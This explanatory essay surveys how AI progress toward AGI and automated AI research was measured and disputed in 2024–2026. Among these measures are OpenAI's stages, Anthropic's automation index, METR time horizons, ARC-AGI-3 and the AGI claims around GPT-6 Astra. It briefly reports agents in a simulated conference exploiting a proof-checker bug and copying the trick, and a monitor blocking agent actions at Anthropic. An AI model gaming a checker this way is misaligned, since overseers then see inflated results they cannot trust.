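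An *embedded evaluator* would work inside an AI company and have continuing access to its models, tests and staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The evaluator could see a worrying result the day it appeared and check whether staff responded to alerts within 30 minutes. The evaluator could also learn of tests the company ran but did not publish, which an auditor who sees only the final report would probably miss.

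Embedded evaluators may come to share the views of the people they work with every day. For this reason, the nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Its inspectors are also public employees, and the regulator can order a reactor to shut down. An evaluator whom an AI company invites, pays and can dismiss would have much less power and might lose access after an unfavourable report. The arrangement would be more convincing if someone else chose and paid the evaluators, and if evaluators could report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's permission.

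Neither remedy determines where the thresholds should be. An honest auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework ignored manipulation or allowed too much risk. Anthropic itself suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. To do this, a government would need the legal power to hold back a model when the company disagrees, and staff who understand the tests.

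## Stages defined by the work AI does, 2024–2026

A danger threshold depends on the worst a model could do or help someone do. OpenAI also has a scale for the useful work its systems can do. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paid particular attention to one kind of work, AI research, because a system that improves AI could help build an even better one. I. J. Good based his argument for an intelligence explosion on the same possibility.

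### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees five levels for tracking its progress towards AGI. It told them that it was at Level 1 but close to Level 2, according to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. OpenAI called them levels but presented them as steps on a path, so they are really stages. The systems of 2026 do very different amounts of the work at each:

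1. *Chatbots* hold conversations. They already did so in 2024.
2. *Reasoners* solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools. AI has gone well beyond this in mathematics. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, cite a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check.
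3. *Agents* take actions. Genewein and colleagues also cite the translation of a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. But agents still need help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully.
4. *Innovators* aid invention. The new mathematics probably qualifies, but there is less evidence from experimental science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a peer-reviewed workshop accepted the first fully AI-generated paper in 2025, while the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment remained short.
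5. *Organizations* do the work of an entire organisation. Even at OpenAI, where agents do much of the coding, people still set the research priorities and decide which models to release.

None of the stages has a defined threshold for when AI has reached it. The Level 4 description, "aiding invention", could fit a spreadsheet or a system that finds and tests a new drug by itself, so two people could disagree by many years about when AI reached that level.

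Goldman also pointed out that the scale included neither AGI nor superintelligence. OpenAI's board had the power to declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences at the time covered only technology developed before that point. Goldman suspected that OpenAI had a strategic reason to avoid the term AGI, but the omission could equally reflect the lack of an agreed definition.

### Could a system skip a stage?

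One objection to the scale is that its stages are different uses of AI, so a system could reach a later stage without passing through the earlier ones.

At least one machine was arguably an innovator without being able to hold a conversation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genetics in the 2000s. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments that would help distinguish between them, ran these with laboratory equipment and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the work, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

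A system can also reach other stages without reaching the one before. Knight Capital's trading software placed orders by itself but could not solve doctoral-level problems. A company that restocks vending machines has to order goods, plan routes and pay its drivers, but it doesn't have to invent anything. A system could therefore do the work of that organisation without being an innovator.

These examples are all narrow, and OpenAI presumably had general-purpose systems in mind, for which the early part of the order is more plausible. An agent that works for hours on an unfamiliar task has to notice its mistakes and change its plan, which requires reasoning. The products also appeared roughly in this order, with ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024 and widely used coding agents in 2025.

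The order is less convincing after that, because AI was producing new mathematics while agents still needed help with half a day's work. King divides scientific AI into assistants, agents, self-driving laboratories and full AI scientists, but says that these classes overlap. OpenAI's similar stages describe the history of its products fairly well, but they are weak evidence about which ability will come next.

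### The automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set dates for a narrower goal. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its target of an automated research intern. It defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, still under human supervision.

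OpenAI's evidence shows that its researchers rely heavily on agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

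The last figure, 3.1, is about what OpenAI would get if each researcher kept a single agent running around the clock, since 24 hours is three eight-hour days. It doesn't show that agents have quadrupled the workforce. An agent might spend much of that time watching an experiment or repeating a failed attempt. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the related point that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

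OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Output of every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. This fits the comparison to an intern, who can run experiments but doesn't usually decide which ones the laboratory should do.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI met its target, because its definition gives no success rate. A system that completes one in five three-day tasks "can" do them, as can one that completes four in five, but only the second would be much use as an intern. OpenAI's figure for human help covers tasks of up to eight hours, while the definition refers to tasks of a few days. OpenAI also wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result itself. OpenAI has not given a pass mark for the automated researcher of 2028 either.

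### How much of its own research Anthropic automates

Anthropic published a more systematic measure later in September. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's research and development on a scale designed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes these levels:

| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI | Less than 10% for everything below AL3 |
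| AL3: collaborates | AI does large parts under close human direction | Roughly two-thirds |
| AL4: leads | AI does most of a task from a general request, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI does everything, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use | None |

The share at AL4 had been below 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and the share at AL3 follows from that figure.

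Anthropic based the ratings on internal documents and messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If the model that rates the records is too generous about what counts as "leading", the index will be too high. The rise since February would still be informative if the model made the same mistake in both months.

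Like other autonomy scales, the index measures who does the work and not how well or how fast they do it. Programmers use *Amdahl's law* to calculate how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the index measures shares of working time, a tenfold speedup in the 26% of work that Claude leads would speed up research by a factor of only 1.31, with nothing else changed. Even if that 26% took no time, the factor would be 1.35. If the work at AL3 also went twice as fast, the factor would be about 2.2. How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research therefore depends mostly on the work it shares with people, which the 26% figure doesn't measure.

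According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces code so quickly at Anthropic that people's ability to review it now limits the pace. Anthropic could remove the delay by reviewing less, but its staff would then understand less of what they were building.

The number of agents makes supervision difficult too. About 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, for a total of more than 21,000 blocked decisions that month. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything wrong, or that the monitor often fails to catch them when they do.

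### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* measures progress from outside the companies. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then has a model attempt the tasks and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In a simplified form, the curve that METR fits is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%.

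The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run. Anthropic explains this, in a passage that Ftrain quotes, about METR's estimate of nearly five hours for one model. In Anthropic's coding product, 99.9% of the model's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes, because a model may work faster than a person and because people interrupt it.

A 50% chance of success is also too low for most jobs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of "at least" 16 hours at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, METR's result was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so a manager who wanted the model to succeed four times in five would have to give it tasks about a fifth as long.

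METR wrote "at least" because 16 hours was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If a test had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, a model that solved three would score 60% on them and one that solved four would score 80%, so a single lucky attempt could add days to the estimated horizon. If a model solved all five, the test would give no upper limit. Other tests have had the same problem. Stanford HAI reports that within months, models reach the top of evaluations that researchers had expected to remain difficult for years.

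Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. To time three people on each of 50 tasks that take 100 hours, METR would have to pay for 15,000 hours of skilled work, or more than seven years of one person's full-time work. By the time it finished, those tasks might also be too easy for newer models. Long projects also tend to have vague goals and many acceptable results, which makes it harder to judge whether a model succeeded.

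### Outside evidence on automated research

OpenAI and Anthropic measure how much research AI helps with, but experts may not accept the resulting research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on unpublished research questions. The researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

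Two cases are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, and a newer model might do better. But the outcome fits OpenAI's finding that agents do a lot of coding and very little high-level planning. It also suggests that the 2025 workshop paper was weaker evidence of research ability than it seemed, since someone who has spent months on a question can notice problems that a workshop reviewer might miss.

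METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case that automation was not yet dangerous. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and to the difficulty of getting accurate answers. It also argued that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which Anthropic had overlooked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

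A high share of automated work may therefore exaggerate a company's progress, while the absence of fully automated work may hide a large speed-up. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop, found that the existing evidence was insufficient and depended on patchy voluntary releases by the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes additional measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing rather than staff, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

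Research by AI leads to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors found that such feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their finding doesn't rule out a real speed-up. AI could make research twice as fast this year, but progress could still level off if the next discoveries were more than twice as hard.

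### From superhuman coder to superintelligence in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of such an acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. Its milestones are stages of automated research:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
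| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best person | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best person | December 2027 |

The gaps are short because each milestone speeds up the work towards the next. If human researchers needed four years for a step and AI made all their work five times as fast, the step would take less than ten months. But if half of that time went on experiments that could not run faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only 1.67 times, and the step would take about two years and five months. Much of the disagreement about the scenario is over how much the need for experiments would fall if the researchers were better.

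At least in the scenario, these milestones have a clear reason for their order, which OpenAI's stages lack. Good coders help build the AI researcher, which then helps build its successor. The superhuman coder is a much higher standard than OpenAI's intern, which does well-defined tasks and often needs help.

The authors never regarded 2027 as certain, and they have since changed their dates. At the end of 2025, they published a new model that put the full automation of coding in the early 2030s, about three years later than their previous model had. They put superintelligence at around 2034. They continued to revise their forecasts in 2026, so these dates reflect what they thought at the time.

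### Four paths from AGI to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows one route, in which AI automates AI research. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes that could reinforce one another, starting from an AGI that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues required a superintelligence to outperform every individual, but Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. In virtually every subject, the system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less.

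#### Scaling

Developers could keep using more computing, larger models and more data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing each dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply *effective compute* by about 11 a year, which the researchers round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years.

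That rate may not last. Spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold each year unless AI earns enough to pay for it, and data centres also need electricity, land and chips. Developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade. They can generate new data with simulations and existing models, but models trained carelessly on their own output can get worse.

More computing power also doesn't automatically produce more intelligence. A chess program that tried every possible sequence of moves would never finish, however fast the computer. Modern programs play well because they have learned which moves are worth examining. Scaling may therefore stop helping unless researchers find better methods.

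#### New paradigms

Researchers might replace today's approach, in which developers train a large model and then mostly leave it unchanged. Genewein and colleagues distinguish gradual additions, such as the ability to keep learning after release, from a change of paradigm, such as a completely new design. They expect some of these additions to be necessary even for AGI.

This path is the hardest to forecast, because anyone who could describe the new paradigm in detail would already have discovered much of it. Researchers may also not recognise a good idea until they have run expensive tests of it on computers designed for the old methods.

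A new approach may be necessary if current models can only recombine human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the *abstraction barrier*, and illustrate it with a model trained only on science from before Newton. They think such a model is highly unlikely to work out general relativity, since it would not even have calculus. A system that could form new concepts might have to test them in physical experiments, and using AI would not make chemical reactions or plant growth any faster.

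The example doesn't show that the barrier exists. Nobody before Newton worked out general relativity either, and people took more than two centuries after him to do it. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did, and then learn from its own results.

#### Collectives of agents

Many AGIs could work together, as people do in companies and universities, so a group might be superintelligent even if each member was only as clever as a typical person. Developers can copy an agent in seconds, along with everything it has learned. An AI chief executive could talk directly to every worker, so there would be less need for layers of managers.

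Coordination gets harder as a group grows. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, but 1,000 can form 499,500, too many for every agent to discuss everything with every other. Copies of the same model may also have the same blind spots. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far copies given different instructions can provide the same benefit.

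Mistakes and bad behaviour can also spread through a group of agents. Genewein and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A larger group would have produced more "proofs", which a careless observer might have mistaken for greater intelligence.

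#### Recursive improvement

AI could improve AI in three ways. It could write better code and design better chips, produce data and tools that later systems learn from, or divide work among specialised agents and use the time saved to specialise further. Weak versions of these feedback loops already exist, since AI helps write research code and produces some of its own training data.

Genewein and colleagues explain that full automation could in theory lead to *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate itself rises with the level already reached. For example, if AI ability starts at 1 and grows exponentially at 10% a year, compounded continuously, that rate stays constant, whereas under hyperbolic growth the rate is 10% multiplied by the current level.

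| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite |

No real system can become infinite, so something would slow its growth first. But the two curves are almost the same in the early years, when people would most want to distinguish them, so nobody can yet tell from a rising index at Anthropic or OpenAI whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

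Research may also get harder as it advances. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that improving computer chips at the historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. But experiments and chip factories would still slow them down, as they would slow down Good's machine.

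Evaluation is a less familiar limit, because a system can improve itself only if there is a way to distinguish better versions from worse ones. In chess, winning is a reliable signal. Nobody has an equivalent for general intelligence beyond the human level, and a system that optimises a flawed test may get better at exploiting the flaws. Developers would then see rising scores without knowing whether the system was more intelligent.

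### A series of changes

Genewein and colleagues doubt that AGI will cause a single great change. The first AGI will be far better than people at many tasks, because today's models already are, and progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly through it to a weak form of superintelligence. They therefore expect a series of large changes, as AI leads to breakthroughs in different fields at different times.

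The limits on the four paths support this because they affect some fields much more than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, but a trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia has to follow people for years. Even a superintelligence could not observe ten years of side effects in a week. Mathematics might therefore change a decade before medicine, even though the same AI would work on both.

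Large changes could also come from better hardware and algorithms alone, without further breakthroughs. If the cost of a given AI task falls by three-quarters each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call the result *cognitive industrialisation*. Thousands of small organisations could then afford projects that only the largest AI companies can pay for now.

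The argument for a series of changes is weaker if recursive improvement becomes very fast. Genewein and colleagues cannot rule out an intelligence explosion, in which many of the changes might arrive within months of one another. Governments and hospitals would have little time to adapt to one change before the next, so they might experience the series as a single event. Genewein and colleagues also assume that researchers will solve safety and alignment well enough, and they admit this is a large assumption. If researchers do not, companies may be unable to trust AI with the research that the fastest path depends on.

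## Measuring the distance to AGI and disputing its arrival, 2025–2026

The figures on automated research show how much work companies give to AI, but they don't measure how close AI is to AGI. In 2025 and 2026, three groups tried to measure that distance by comparing AI with people one ability at a time. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test that would show it.

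### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. The list leaves out the theory's physical abilities, such as motor skills.

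| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain a well-known historical event | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around a few available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
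| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points between the two models, but long-term memory and speed contributed nothing to the increase. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

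Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions. This lets an evaluator use the best test available at the time and reword any question that a company may have trained its model on. But two evaluators can reach different scores, and someone has to repeat the evaluation for each new model. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the same scores. The often-quoted 57% is a rating of a model from August 2025, so it is of little use for judging the models that people argued over a year later.

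A model can sometimes use one ability to make up for the lack of another. Developers put whole sets of documents into a model's working memory because it cannot store them permanently, and they connect it to a search engine because it misremembers facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is. The warning is convincing for work that takes weeks, since a model that retains nothing between sessions needs ever longer notes. It is less convincing for search. Looking up a tax rate does not make an accountant less competent, and most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, however it does it.

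A deeper problem with borrowing categories from human psychology is that abilities may not be related in AI systems as they are in people. Someone who does well at one kind of mental test tends to do well at others, which is why a few hours of testing can predict how a person will cope at university. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that researchers have to check how abilities relate to one another in AI before they interpret scores built on the human categories. It cites a 2026 study by Jung and co-authors, who ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires measure attitudes more than abilities, so the result is a reason for caution about Hendrycks and colleagues' method but doesn't refute it.

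### What a total hides

One system could score 6 out of 10 on each of the ten domains, while another scores 10 on six domains and 0 on the other four. Both total 60, but their lowest scores are 6 and 0. If the second system's zeros include long-term memory and vision, it might translate a contract perfectly but be unable to learn a client's preferences or read a chart. The first would be mediocre at all three. A translation agency should choose the second system, and a small office that needs a general assistant should probably choose the first, but neither could tell this from the totals.

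One remedy is to use an average that penalises unevenness. If each domain score *x* runs from 0 to 1, the *generalised mean* is:

mean = ((*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and both systems get 60%. When *p* is ½, the first system still gets 60% but the second gets 36%. As *p* approaches 0, the second system's score falls towards zero, because strength in one domain can no longer make up for a score of zero in another. *Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines the results for a range of values of *p*. GPT-5 scores about 24% by that method, compared with an ordinary average of 58% in an early version of the ratings.

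The lower figure is a better guide to whether GPT-5 could replace a person in a job that uses every ability, but it is very sensitive to the model's zero for long-term memory storage. When *p* is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0, but it would rise to about 39% if the model earned 1% of the marks for long-term memory storage, though no user would notice the difference.

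Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total score can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, like a brilliant colleague with amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. Its staff worked with more than 50 outside experts to describe nine human abilities, each with five levels. The OECD does not add the levels up into an overall score. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators* describes level 1 as very basic functioning and level 5 as full human capacity. The levels between them run from narrow, specialised systems to more general ones.

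The OECD put AI at level 3 for four abilities and level 2 for five:

- *Level 3*: language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory.
- *Level 2*: social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence.

The list is broader than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work. A system could do every office job as well as people do and still be at level 2 for picking up a cup, so AI could reach AGI in the usual sense without reaching level 5 on everything in the list. This breadth is useful to a labour ministry because cleaners and electricians need to know what robots can do.

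The ratings date from November 2024, and the OECD describes the indicators as a beta version. The level 2 rating for problem solving predates most reasoning models and the new mathematics AI produced in 2026. In 2026 the OECD used the indicators to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, by comparing the abilities a job requires with those AI has. A small gap means high exposure. If the AI ratings are now too low, the estimated gaps will be too large and jobs will look less exposed than they are.

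### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the most careful comparison of AI with people. They identify eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two others, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

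An evaluation has three steps:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be secret, so that no developer can train a model on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including the same instructions and access to tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school degree.
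3. Work out what share of the people the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten results as a profile with an estimate of the uncertainty.

Google DeepMind's earlier levels compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so the standard for accounting is an average accountant. Most people in the new sample have never studied accounting, so a system could beat 95% of them at an accounting problem and still be a poor accountant. The sample is much better suited to testing general faculties such as attention than professional work, and Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system also has to test it on the job it will do.

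Beating the median on all ten faculties is nevertheless a demanding standard, because most people would be below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. The actual share is larger because people who are good at one tend to be good at others. A system that passed would be more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with.

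Burnell and colleagues illustrated the profiles with three imaginary systems and didn't rate a real one. They found that good tests were missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the existing tests were public. In March 2026, therefore, nobody could yet apply their framework for measuring AGI in full.

### ARC-AGI and the ability to learn

In 2019 François Chollet, a French AI researcher, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns something new. He objects to measuring it by what a system can already do, because developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data, just as a student can memorise the answers to past exams. The ARC-AGI tests are based on Chollet's proposal, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, just as efficiently.

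The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. In one of them, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level. The median among those who completed a level became its standard. A program that tries every button may eventually win, but it will use far more actions than a person.

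Models were very bad at this at first. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September GPT-6 Astra got two very different results, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains by the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
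|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The adapter also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to fit the context window. The harness affected performance much more than reasoning effort did, since Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and the highest effort.

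OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation greatly improved the results of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs the same set-up for every company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

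Astra's 62.7% is the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%, because both come from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, had compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which made an eightfold improvement look almost thirteenfold. But the 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do in the form OpenAI sells it, and it comes from conditions closer to those of the human players, who could remember what they had just been thinking. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system for similar reasons, though they admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it.

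With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient, but it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike running a school or settling a dispute between neighbours. ARC Prize designed the test to reveal things that people can easily learn and AI cannot, so a high score shows only that these games no longer reveal any.

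When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change the standard after seeing Astra's result. This counters the possible objection that it simply makes a new test whenever a model passes the old one.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

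Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was less cautious. He wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to The Next Web (2026), he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, which would mean it predated Astra.

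Huang's claim could still be true, but his interest in selling chips is a reason to ask for evidence, and he gave none beyond the model itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued in the same article that the claims did not fit OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work.

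The AGI Society, which organises an academic conference on AGI, tried to supply the missing test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with proposed tests from the imitation game onwards. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test of work automation. For some of the older proposed tests, the Society could cite only evidence about earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on others. The paper concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

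The percentages also use different units. Without a human result for the same tasks, a score of 41.4% might be far above or far below an office worker's, so it does not show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

The comparison usefully distinguishes the unreleased OpenAI model that produced the proposed proof about fluid flow from Astra, which then helped put the proof into a form that a computer could check. A discovery by one system is not evidence that another is general, even when the same company owns both.

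### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about language models, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

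1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and explain the characters' motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
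8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage regard success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra's results make the fourth and tenth plausible, since it learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly and helped to formalise a difficult proof. However, these results do not cover "almost any" game or arbitrary proofs. The sixth is more doubtful because evaluators still called a later version of Astra bad at software engineering in November.

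Forrester, a consultancy that thinks a barely competent AGI has arrived, objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. A person who could do everything except the three prize-winning tasks would score seven and fail, so the test does require at least one achievement beyond almost everyone. Forrester adds that Marcus should have used *A Definition of AGI*, which he co-authored and which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

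Marcus can defend the ten tasks on the grounds that success on them would convince even a sceptic. A system that wrote a great novel, made a major discovery and learned new games in an afternoon would surely be general. But failure on them is weak evidence that a system is not AGI, since nearly all people would fail too. By contrast, failure on ARC-AGI-3 can be good evidence that something is missing, but success on it proves much less. Marcus made a stronger point when he said that Huang had given no definition.

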